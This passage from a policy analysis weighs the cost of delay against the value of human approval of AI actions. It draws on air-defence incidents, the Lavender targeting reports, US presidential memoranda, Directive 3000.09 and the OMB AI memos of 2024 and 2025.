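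It is hard to say how quickly d falls in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* relies on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and time beyond about seven seconds helped them little. The group therefore wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for some defensive systems. The comparison is loose, because a driver needs to understand the road ahead, while a naval officer may have to work out whether a radio signal really came from the ship in a satellite photograph. Five seconds is very little time for that, and the group calls the figure a minimum that commanders can raise.

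Better AI also changes the calculation by lowering p. But d may fall as well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that people who hand over more of the work lose their command of it and become worse at noticing mistakes. If p fell to 0.005 and d to 0.25, the depot officer's $100 review would be worth $12.50.

An opponent raises c, but also has every reason to make the machine's errors more frequent and more expensive. Suppose the enemy feeds false locations to the depot's system, and 30% of the changes are now wrong. If the officer still catches half of the errors, her minute is worth $1,500, which is more than the delay costs even under fire. Supporters of the speed argument usually count only the added cost of waiting.

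### Moving control to the design stage

Some critics of last-minute approval want humans to exercise control earlier. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van, though most white vans are harmless. Soldiers who are too slow to shoot may let an attacker through, while those too quick to shoot may kill a family. No system can eliminate both errors, so somebody has to decide how much of each to accept. Santoro wants commanders and officials to decide in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because a frightened soldier with seconds to spare will not decide consistently.

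In response to the objection that war is too unpredictable for this, he asks why one exhausted operator would do better in a situation too new for a model with extensive data to handle. Johnson would reply that people can look for the best explanation of something they have never seen, while a model depends on what it has learned. Petrov is a good example for Johnson, but one famous success does not show how often operators are right.

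Santoro still wants operators to watch the running system for signs of general failure, such as a drift in the kinds of targets it engages, and to step in when they see one. In the terms used for the wholesaler's accounts department, this is pre-authorization with a person on the loop.

Hill and Gerras similarly suggest that an AI designed to consider the danger to people might choose more compassionately than a person who relies on a decision aid. They cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. The research concerns hiring rather than combat, but it suggests that involving a person does not guarantee a humane decision.

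The design-stage reply is a strong answer to the idea that a hurried signature makes a weapon safe, but it is weaker on how anyone would discover that the design was wrong. If the error rate tripled from 2% to 6%, the operator would see about three errors in fifty engagements instead of the one she expected. Even if she learned promptly which engagements were errors, the difference could easily be bad luck. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed the underlying problem in industrial plants, where automation can make the work harder for the operator left responsible for abnormal conditions. Santoro's monitors would face the same difficulties, and they could not undo the engagements that had alerted them.

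Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. Santoro thinks military justice can handle this, because it already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and could do the same for engineers and procurement officers. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* gives a less confident assessment, listing "attribution gaps" and escalation among the risks of highly autonomous systems that remove human judgment from the point of action. Santoro's proposal would be easier to accept if he explained who outside the design team checks the balance the team has chosen, and how often.

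### Missile defence, target lists and a benefits claim

Missile defence is the best case for acting without approval. Systems such as Trophy, which protects vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles, have milliseconds to respond, so the rocket would arrive before any human review, however short, was finished. A mistaken shot at a projectile also usually does little harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt these systems from its five-second rule but apply the rule by default to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft.

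Air defence systems sometimes mistake friendly aircraft for threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide before its battery shot down a British Tornado. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would have to take a deliberate step before a launch. A tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically at another friendly aircraft. He either did not know the system would fire or had forgotten. The Army had added a human step, but the person taking it did not understand what he was authorizing. Because crews have so little time for each shot, the approval that counts is the earlier decision to switch on automatic fire against certain kinds of target in a certain area.

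A target list is different. An AI system called Lavender reportedly helped the Israeli military choose people to bomb in Gaza. One officer told reporters that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His d in the formula was close to zero. An error meant killing people who should not have been targets, and ten more minutes of checking would have done little harm if the target would still be there the next day. Some targets do move, and delay matters for those.

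Much of the pressure in that account came from the machine's own output. Another officer said that the targets never ended, and that 36,000 more were waiting. Reviewing that many would take 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each, which is 25 days for thirty people working eight hours a day. A commander may not want to wait 25 days, but that is a choice about staffing and how many people to bomb, and it doesn't show that the enemy's decision cycle was faster.

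Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to recommend whether to pay a claim. (These numbers are also invented.) If p, d and L are the same as at the depot, a caseworker's approval is again worth $100. Her ten minutes cost about $7 in wages, and the claimant loses $50 for each day the money is late, or about 35 cents for ten minutes. The approval is therefore worth far more than the roughly $7.35 it costs. Santoro concedes that human oversight can sometimes work in service delivery, where errors are visible, officials can revisit decisions and delay is tolerable. He may be too optimistic about visibility, since a wrongful refusal never shows up as an error if the claimant gives up.

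If the claim instead waits three weeks for a caseworker, the delay costs $1,050, far more than the $100 her approval is worth. The agency could hire more caseworkers, or immediately pay the claims the AI accepts and have people review only the refusals. With the second option, the agency would lose some money to mistaken payments, but it might recover part of it later.

No rival is trying to decide the claim first, so the premises about tempo, the faster cycle and the opponent's rules do not apply. Businesses do have rivals, and a firm that has a person approve every invoice may pay more for its bookkeeping than one that does not. But it has time to notice the difference and respond, unlike a ship under missile attack. Civilian work with a real attacker, such as cyber defence, is closer to the military case. The premise that approval is the slowest step does carry over almost everywhere,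 and it will become true of more kinds of work as AI takes over the other steps. But a slow step can still be worth the time it takes, as the caseworker's ten minutes are.

Anyone who wants to remove approval from ordinary civilian work therefore needs another argument, which could be that reviewers cost too much or that they review badly. Himmelreich (2026) makes the second argument in *Humans Out of the Loop*. He argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones and so ignore the AI's advice when it would help them most, and that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. His argument does not depend on there being an adversary, and if he is right about reviewers, giving them more time may not help much.

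## What the White House documents say about speed

Four White House documents show that Presidents Biden and Trump both told national security agencies to move faster on AI, but neither wrote that human approval was slowing them down. The Biden White House issued NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and a companion paper with most of its detailed rules, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The Trump White House issued *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) and then NSPM-11.

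The public text of the four White House documents doesn't contain "decision advantage" or "machine speed". However, NSM-25 has a classified annex and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11, so either term may appear in classified text.

The table separates how fast an organisation buys, approves and deploys AI (adoption speed) from how fast a deployed system moves from information to action (decision speed).

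| Document | Speed phrases | Kind of speed | Clauses on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 (October 2024) | "responsible speed"; "decisive edge"; faster purchasing and certification | Adoption | "a responsible human chain of command and control"; a warning about automation bias; oversight of high-impact uses, with waivers |
| Framework (October 2024) | Almost none; officials should remove barriers to "responsible use" | Adoption | Nine prohibited uses, including a nuclear clause; "human consideration and/or oversight" of high-impact uses; one-year waivers |
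| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | "aggressively adopt"; "try-first"; "as quickly as practicable" | Adoption, and in places the speed of office work | None on approving or overseeing what a system does |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | "accelerate AI adoption"; "without delay"; "rapid onboarding" | Adoption, with one mention of "time-sensitive" missions | Controllable systems; accountable commanders; a chain of command; "human oversight" only in a remark about competitors |

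### Responsible speed in NSM-25

Biden warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if its government did not act with "responsible speed". He wanted agencies to move quickly both to use AI for national security and to make sure American AI was safe. For example, he required the Department of Energy to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model's nuclear knowledge within 30 days of its nuclear security agency getting access to the model. (A frontier model is a general-purpose system near the cutting edge.) Hegseth later allowed 30 days for putting newly released models into use.

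In a passage about history, the Biden White House credited American security institutions with pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion to gain a "decisive edge". That edge comes from having a technology the enemy lacks. Radar arguably gave commanders a decision advantage as well, since a defender who sees bombers coming earlier has longer to decide, but the White House did not make that point.

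Most of his specific orders about speed concerned purchasing. A working group had 210 days to recommend changes to the federal purchasing rules, including ways to buy AI faster "while maintaining appropriate checks to mitigate safety risks". It also had to make bidding simpler for companies without experienced contracting staff. Agencies had to speed up the "responsible approval" of AI for use on national security systems.

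"Approval" in that last order means permission to install a system, not permission for each action the system takes. Suppose an intelligence agency needs nine months to test software that flags travellers as possible terrorists, negotiate the contract and certify the software for a classified network. Suppose also that an analyst then spends ten minutes checking each flag before anyone acts on it. Biden's orders could have cut the nine months to three without changing the time spent checking each flag.

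Biden came closest to discussing the speed of action when he told the National Security Agency to develop tests of how far AI models, if misused by attackers, "could accelerate offensive cyber operations". A similar fear had led Robert Work to conclude in 2015 that machines should handle some kinds of defence. Biden did not draw that conclusion, at least in the unclassified text.

He wanted the armed forces to use AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control". A chain of command establishes who is responsible for an action, which is a weaker requirement than having someone approve it. For example, a commander who switches on an air defence battery is responsible for every interceptor it fires, even those there was no time to consider.

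Besides automation bias, NSM-25 lists the risk that operators may not understand a system well enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer who lacks that understanding can approve every action the system proposes and still contribute very little judgment.

### The Framework's prohibited uses and waivers

The Framework turned section 4.2 of NSM-25 into rules for AI in national security systems. Agencies could not use AI with the "intent or purpose" of doing any of the following:

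- profiling, targeting or tracking people solely because they exercised their legal rights
- unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantaging people because of race, sex, disability, religion or similar traits
- inferring a person's emotional state from data about them, unless there was a lawful and justified reason
- inferring religion, race, political identity or similar traits from biometric data alone
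- estimating collateral damage and casualties before an attack, unless the system had been through rigorous testing and trained staff oversaw the estimates
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status or admission to the country
- circulating intelligence based solely on AI output without warning readers that it was
- removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

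Most of these bans protect civil liberties and don't address speed. The immigration ban does require a person to make the final decision, however fast the software is. An agency could let AI write an entire intelligence report if it labelled the report.

The nuclear clause is the only passage in the four texts that uses the phrase "in the loop". It covers the steps that inform a president as well as those that carry out the order. The informing steps matter because a false warning can do its damage before the president decides anything. Stanislav Petrov had a similar role in 1983, when his job was to inform his superiors.

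The words "intent or purpose" leave a gap. Suppose an agency gave a warning officer so much machine output that she could only pass it along. The agency would not have removed her, and it could truthfully deny having tried to.

A larger category of high-impact uses was allowed with minimum safeguards. The traveller-flagging software would have been in this category, because its flags could affect a person's liberty or ability to enter the country. Before using it, the agency would have had to show that it did the job better than the alternatives, test it in realistic conditions, and train analysts in its limits and likely failures. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the software would also have had to evaluate it. These steps take time, but none of them involves a person approving an individual flag.

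The safeguard closest to such approval is "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight of AI-based decisions or actions". The agency could have satisfied it by having an analyst check every flag. The "and/or" would probably also have allowed a supervisor on the loop, who watched the system as a whole. But the immigration ban would still have required a person to make any decision to refuse a traveller entry.

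The high-impact list also includes malicious software that lets AI rewrite code "automatically and without human oversight" in ways that risk unintended effects, autonomous spread or damage to critical infrastructure. Little else in the Framework comes as close to addressing machine speed. The Biden administration required safeguards for such software rather than banning it, so even the more cautious of the two presidents did not require human approval of each step in every case. For AI in weapons, the Framework defers to Directive 3000.09.

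An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a minimum safeguard for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. One permitted reason was that the safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An official could have used this reason to argue that ten minutes per flag delayed urgent work too much.

She would have had to grant the waiver in writing and report it to the national security adviser within three days, and she could not have delegated the decision. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year. Waivers covered only the minimum safeguards, so she could not have used one to avoid the nuclear clause.

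### Adoption in the AI Action Plan

The Action Plan opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The race is mostly about developing and spreading the technology. The White House argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Marco Rubio signed the introduction as national security adviser, alongside two technology advisers, so people familiar with the Pentagon's vocabulary presumably read it. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes the plan as applying mainly to government, although much of it concerns private industry.

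The plan identifies a "bottleneck" in the "limited and slow adoption" of AI, especially in large, established organisations. The White House singled out healthcare as particularly slow. This delay occurs before a hospital has bought a machine, whereas the delay in the military argument occurs when a commander holds up a machine that is ready to act.

To speed up AI adoption, the White House wanted a "try-first" culture across American industry. It recommended places where companies could quickly deploy and test AI tools with regulators' support, along with national standards and better measurement of whether AI makes people more productive. Its reasons for slow adoption included distrust, complicated regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", and if that last reason is right, some rules would speed adoption up.

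"Try-first" does not specify who approves what during the trial. A hospital might try an agent that drafts replies to patients for a nurse to send, or one that sends the replies itself, and either would count as trying first. A manager who wanted to drop the nurse's approval could quote the slogan in support, but would still have to give reasons for dropping it.

The passage on civilian government comes closer to decision speed. It recommends AI for "accelerating slow and often manual internal processes", which often include a caseworker's signature. Its stated aims are efficiency and more responsive service, and it does not mention an opponent or draw on military theory. The recommendation is probably the sentence in the plan that bears most directly on civilian approval.

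The defence passage is more forceful. It says the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its military preeminence, while making sure that its use of AI is "secure and reliable". That sentence and the recommendations under it are about bringing AI into the Department of Defense. The recommendations include talent programmes, a virtual proving ground for testing and priority access to commercial computing in an emergency. The White House introduced them by noting that the department has "unique operational needs within the Federal government", so the passage does not transfer easily to civilian agencies such as the Department of Agriculture.

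The White House also recommended regularly comparing AI adoption by American security agencies with adoption by those of competitors and adversaries, and asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adjust their own programmes in response. This treats adoption as an arms race. Counting a rival's AI tools does not show whether they work or what its officers must approve, so an agency could feel pressure to catch up with a rival whose tools are ineffective.

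One recommendation in the defence section could directly affect human approval. The White House asked the department to list workflows to automate across its main operational and supporting functions. After successfully automating a workflow, the department should try to switch it to AI "permanently" and "as quickly as practicable".

In a hypothetical office that pays soldiers' travel claims, a clerk approves each payment. The department could automate only the paperwork, or the approval as well. The plan does not define success. If officials measure it by claims paid per day, the version without the clerk will look better, at least until someone finds that it has paid false claims.

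The word "permanently" matters less in a recommendation than it would in an order, but a department that followed the advice would tend to lose the people who knew how to do the work by hand. Bainbridge observed that operators in industrial plants who have to take over in an emergency will be out of practice, and the same applies here. Sensible managers would want to keep the manual process available for a while after the switch. The White House did recommend planning for AI failures in a separate passage on incident response.

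The White House also gave a reason for caution, two pages before the phrase "aggressively adopt". It wrote that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to predict what a given system will do. It added that this unpredictability can make advanced AI "challenging to use" in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake".

As a remedy, the plan recommended a research programme led by DARPA on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its output), ways of controlling AI and resistance to hostile inputs. It also recommended a hackathon in which outside researchers would look for weaknesses. If the plan had applied the comparison between the benefits and drawbacks of approval, it might have included a temporary rule on approval. An unpredictable system is more likely to propose something wrong, so a competent reviewer is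 more useful until the research succeeds. The plan has no such rule, though the Pentagon's weapons directive and OMB's memorandum were already in force and did not depend on it.

### NSPM-11's four pillars

The word "speed" does not appear in NSPM-11, but the memorandum is full of haste. Trump accused previous administrations of "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". The White House organised the new policy around four pillars:

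- **Adoption:** agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** agencies use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission requires.
- **Assurance:** AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", agencies must test them, and no outside company may be able to switch them off.
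- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

The closest reference to decision speed is a promise to equip staff for "complex, time-sensitive, and highly-consequential missions". Trump did not say whether he meant missions that leave no time for human approval, such as stopping a rocket, or those that simply have a deadline, such as a translation needed within the hour.

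"Human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The complaint resembles one premise of the military argument, that the opponent will drop human approval. Trump stated it as fact, without naming a country or offering evidence, but did not conclude that the United States should disregard oversight too. He promised to accelerate "in line with American values", which implies that appropriate human oversight is one of them, but none of the four pillars explicitly requires it.

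The pillars' requirements are compatible with several kinds of human control. For example, a system would be "controllable" if a person could freeze it, as the wholesaler's clerk can. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which seems to exclude AI agents. But those individuals could still approve a whole class of actions in advance.

The accountability pillar is also narrower than its name suggests. It makes commanders responsible for obligations on speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but it does not mention targeting errors, such as a system striking the wrong building. Other military rules cover those errors, so the omission may not matter much.

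The biggest immediate change came on June 5, when Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the Framework. This ended the nine bans and the annual count of waivers. The unclassified text of NSPM-11 has no nuclear clause, although the classified annex or the rules for nuclear forces may contain one.

Trump gave officials 90 days to issue a new governance policy for AI in national security systems. In the meantime, the agency with the traveller-flagging software would have had four broad pillars and any internal rules it still applied. It also had to obey the Constitution and federal statutes, as before, but it may have had no government-wide rule requiring it to assign an analyst to the flags.

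### The deadlines and what followed

NSPM-11 sets eleven dated tasks. Ninety days from signature was September 3, 2026, and 120 days was October 3.

| Purpose | Due September 3 | Due October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, testing and security | Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons; governance policy for national security systems | Joint strategy on AI risk; standard testing methods; partnerships with companies to secure their AI |
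| Access to AI | Roadmap for computing power, including a test range | Faster purchasing of new models; exchanges of data and models between agencies |
| People | None | A reserve of outside experts; a training curriculum |
| Not public | Classified annex | None |

Nearly half of the tasks concern rules, testing or security, more than one might expect from the memorandum's tone. Oddly, though, the weapons directive was due a month before the standard testing methods, so the government had to decide how far to trust autonomous systems before it had agreed on how to test them.

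Trump wanted the new directive to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and he ordered a yearly review. A week after he signed the memorandum, the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that the update might "radically" change the American approach to AI in war. Six weeks before the deadline, Tan (2026) argued for a more modest revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and complained that no one could agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

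It is unclear whether Hegseth met the September 3 deadline. Outsiders may never find out whether some of the other tasks were finished on time, because the annex is secret and the risk strategy and testing methods go to White House officials for review before any publication.

The Pentagon issued a related instruction in the same weeks, although it is not one of the eleven. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the department's chief information officer approved "Accelerated Mission Software" on August 31, effective September 8. The instruction calls AI a "force multiplier" for speed and quality in writing software. It also treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

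In one instruction, an official demanded faster software and kept human authorization for the changes most likely to do harm. This is useful evidence because writing software is much closer to civilian work than missile defence is. Programmers may still not have enough time to review the code properly.

### Whether NSPM-11 puts speed before caution

Small Wars Journal described NSPM-11 as a decisive shift away from "cautious governance first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), describing the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights and privacy law as "lip service". Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations gave a more mixed assessment in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* and suggested what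 Congress should do next.

Small Wars Journal is right about the new emphasis but makes the old policy sound slower than it was. Biden also ordered faster purchasing, certification and hiring. The larger difference is that Biden attached specific bans and safeguards to his demand for speed, while Trump attached general principles and told officials to write the rules later.

EPIC has a good case that guardrails disappeared on June 5. The replacement policy could restore most of the Framework or very little of it, so the lasting loss is not yet clear. The old guardrails had limits, since officials could waive the safeguards and no citizen could enforce them in court.

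The assurance pillar, the testing tasks and the word "deliberate" are also reasonable grounds for thinking the Trump administration was being cautious. Most of this caution concerns whether a system works and whether the government or an outsider controls it. An agency could address all of these concerns with a well-tested system that acts without waiting for anyone's approval.

The White House texts contain some of the military argument's premises. All except the Framework warn about competitors, and NSPM-11 adds that those competitors neglect human oversight. None of the texts claims that human approval is the slowest step or concludes that the United States should remove it. Both presidents complained about delays in acquiring AI and putting it to use, but the public texts contain no presidential statement that people decide too slowly. The classified annexes might contain one.

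Faster adoption can still make human approval more valuable. If an agency shortens its testing and the share of wrong outputs rises from 2% to 4%, a reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents twice as much harm as before. The agency therefore has more reason to keep its reviewers.

It may also give them less time. Suppose ten analysts check 480 traveller flags a day, at ten minutes each. The agency then quickly adopts three more tools that each produce as many flags, without hiring anyone. The analysts now have two and a half minutes per flag, although no one decided to weaken human approval.

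## Where defence rules and civilian rules require a person

Few military or civilian rules require a person to approve each action an AI system takes. Most only require designers to leave room for human judgment, or give someone already harmed by a decision the right to have a person review it.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The central clause of its 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

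This is a design requirement, and a weapon can meet it if a commander decides when and where to switch it on, even if nobody approves its individual shots. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", but it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Much of the directive covers how to get such a weapon approved. Breaking Defense quotes an official who pointed out that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

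The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the targets, and the weapon engages only those. Tan roughly equates this category with having a human in the loop. He roughly equates "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can interrupt, with having a human on the loop. The directive allows the operator to select a narrow group of targets at once, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a particular model.

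An officer who sends a drone to destroy the six tanks beside a certain bridge is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she sends it to destroy any tank of that model it finds, she is using an autonomous weapon, and she has pre-authorized a class of targets much as the wholesaler pre-authorized small invoices. The directive permits both, but senior officials must normally approve the autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before anyone uses it.

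Three officials give each approval. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator for more input. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. These reviews are close to the design-stage control that Michael Santoro favours, and they may take place years before the weapon is fired.

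The directive makes one clear exception for speed, which exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". This matches Robert Work's 2015 argument, because such attacks come too fast, or in too many pieces, for people to handle one by one. The exception covers only weapons that target equipment, and an operator must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. If an enemy fires a rocket from close range, the operator may not have time to stop the interception and can only switch the system off before the next one. The human-judgment clause still applies to these weapons.

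In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The waiver does not apply to the clause requiring human judgment.

The directive has larger gaps because it does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It probably would not cover a battle management agent that drafts plans for a general's staff, although it would cover the weapons used to carry out those plans. The cyber exemption predates the current enthusiasm for AI agents, since it already appears in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

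The human-judgment clause barely changed between 2012 and 2023. A Department of War article quotes an official who called the 2023 version "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clarify ambiguities in the old text, including this clause. The vague wording lets one rule cover both a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts people, but an officer cannot tell from it when she must approve a shot herself. The revision that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 does not appear to be public.

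Congress may settle part of the question. On June 10, 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the directive's clause on human judgment into statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than the directive's design clause, which concerns what the weapon allows. An officer who could exercise judgment but never did would satisfy that clause but not the committee's. However, the draft keeps the word "appropriate" and is not law.

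### Nuclear weapons

The clearest American commitment to human approval concerns nuclear weapons. The Framework's nuclear clause, which Trump rescinded, repeated a promise in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" in informing the president and carrying out the president's orders. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can check whether the other keeps its word.

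In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. Because this is a statute, a later president cannot rescind it with a memorandum. It is still weaker than the 2022 promise, because it is a statement of policy with no penalty. It also covers carrying out the order and confirming that it is genuine, but does not mention the warning systems that inform the president.

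Officials have promised most plainly to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, even though the argument from speed should be strongest there, since a president facing incoming missiles might have only minutes. Weighing the harm from delay against the harm that approval prevents explains why. An error could start a nuclear war, so human review is worth a long delay even if the reviewer catches only a small share of errors.

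### OMB's memoranda of 2024 and 2025

The Biden administration set AI rules for civilian agencies in 2024 with OMB's M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration replaced them in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

M-24-10 and M-25-21 both apply their main safeguards to AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. M-24-10 had separate categories for rights and safety, and some of its duties, including notice and the opt-out, applied only to the rights category. M-25-21 has a single category, high-impact AI.

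| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of actions | Agencies identify what AI may not do without additional human oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Looser |
| Fail-safe | Required when a person cannot step in immediately | Required when practicable and consistent with existing practice | Looser |
| Operator training | Required, including on automation bias | Required, without naming automation bias | Mostly kept |
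| Telling people about an adverse AI decision | Required, with exceptions | No such duty | Dropped |
| Human review on appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate | Kept |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
| Deciding that a listed use is not covered | The Chief AI Officer decides and reports to OMB within 30 days | Another official may decide and notify the Chief AI Officer | Looser |
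| Pilots with real users | Covered | Exempt if limited in scale and duration | Looser |
| Waivers | The Chief AI Officer decides and reports to OMB within 30 days | The same | Kept |
| Signature accepting the risk | None | Required from a particular person | Added |

The first row matters most for AI agents. Under M-24-10, a benefits agency had to review what its AI did and identify any actions the AI could not take alone. OMB did not name those actions, so the agency could have decided after this review that there were none. Under M-25-21, the agency can skip the review and choose whatever oversight it considers suitable, perhaps a supervisor who checks a sample of decisions each week.

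M-24-10 therefore did not require a person to approve everything either. KMWorld's *Federal agencies directed to draw up AI safeguards for government use* reports two examples the White House gave of its effects. Air travellers could refuse face recognition without being delayed, and in federal healthcare a person had to oversee how staff verified diagnostic AI results. Neither example required a person to approve every result, though a hospital could have chosen to have a doctor do so.

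Before the opt-out was removed, a woman applying for a housing loan could ask for a caseworker at the start. Now she can ask for human review only after the software's output has counted against her. She may not know to ask, because the agency no longer has to notify her that AI was involved. Other laws may still entitle her to a letter explaining the refusal.

Replacing M-24-10 with M-25-21 also postponed agencies' duties. M-24-10 required agencies to comply by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI. M-25-21 gave them 365 days from April 3, 2025, to document that they were following the new practices, so an agency that had missed the first deadline got more than a year extra.

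The new signature requirement does add human authorization. For each high-impact use, a particular person must accept the risk in writing after receiving an independent reviewer's comments. That person authorizes the system as a whole. An official who signs for a system that will handle 200,000 claims knows much less about any one of them than a caseworker would.

Both memoranda let a Chief AI Officer waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The Framework also allows waivers on the second ground. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver where the law allows. An agency that neither follows a safeguard nor waives it must stop using the AI. When a commenter doubted that OMB had the authority to order this, OMB (2024) cited the AI in Government Act.

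Both memoranda, issued under different administrations, contain the same footnote about speed. OMB wrote that an AI safety mechanism may have to act immediately to prevent harm, and that it would not be practicable to have a person approve each activation. OMB seems to have had in mind something like software that closes a valve when it detects a gas leak. This is the closest either memorandum comes to discussing machine speed, and it does not involve an opponent.

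Outside experts disagreed about how much had changed. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes the new category as narrower and focused on systems with significant consequences. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government’s new AI use, procurement standards*, called the new rules "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place". He is right about the structure, which survived almost intact, but several changes make it easier to avoid human involvement, and only the signature clearly adds to it.

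OMB's stated reasons were mostly administrative. It wanted better services, better value for taxpayers and less bureaucracy. An accompanying fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk, recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates" instead of people "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". OMB did cite Trump's aim of "global AI dominance" and listed national security among the benefits of American AI, but it did not argue that US officials decide more slowly than a rival's. When it asked agencies to make "swift action" possible, it was discussing who may accept the risk of using an AI system, so it was referring to the speed of adoption.

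### Human review as a way out of the rules

In late August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, told other agencies that they had read the high-impact category too broadly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in* (2026) reports that AI that helps evaluate job applicants will probably fall outside the category. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026) explains that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an authorized official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result.

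OPM thus treats human review as a reason to exempt the AI from the other safeguards, including advance testing and an impact assessment, though it still expects agencies to check regularly that their tools work. M-25-21 is stricter than this suggests. In it, OMB presumes pre-employment screening to be high-impact and says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

Whether an official has independently reviewed an applicant depends on which files she reads. If software ranks 400 applicants and she studies only the top 20 files, she has reviewed those 20 independently, but the ranking effectively decided the other 380. To meet OPM's condition for everyone, she would have to read the remaining files too. That takes staff, and an Agriculture Department official has already said that cuts make keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in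 the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

OPM's reasons again concern adoption and office work. It wants to cut the average time to hire to 80 days and improve hiring quality. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies were "overly cautious" and described AI as "a complement to human judgment", according to Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026).

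### The EU AI Act

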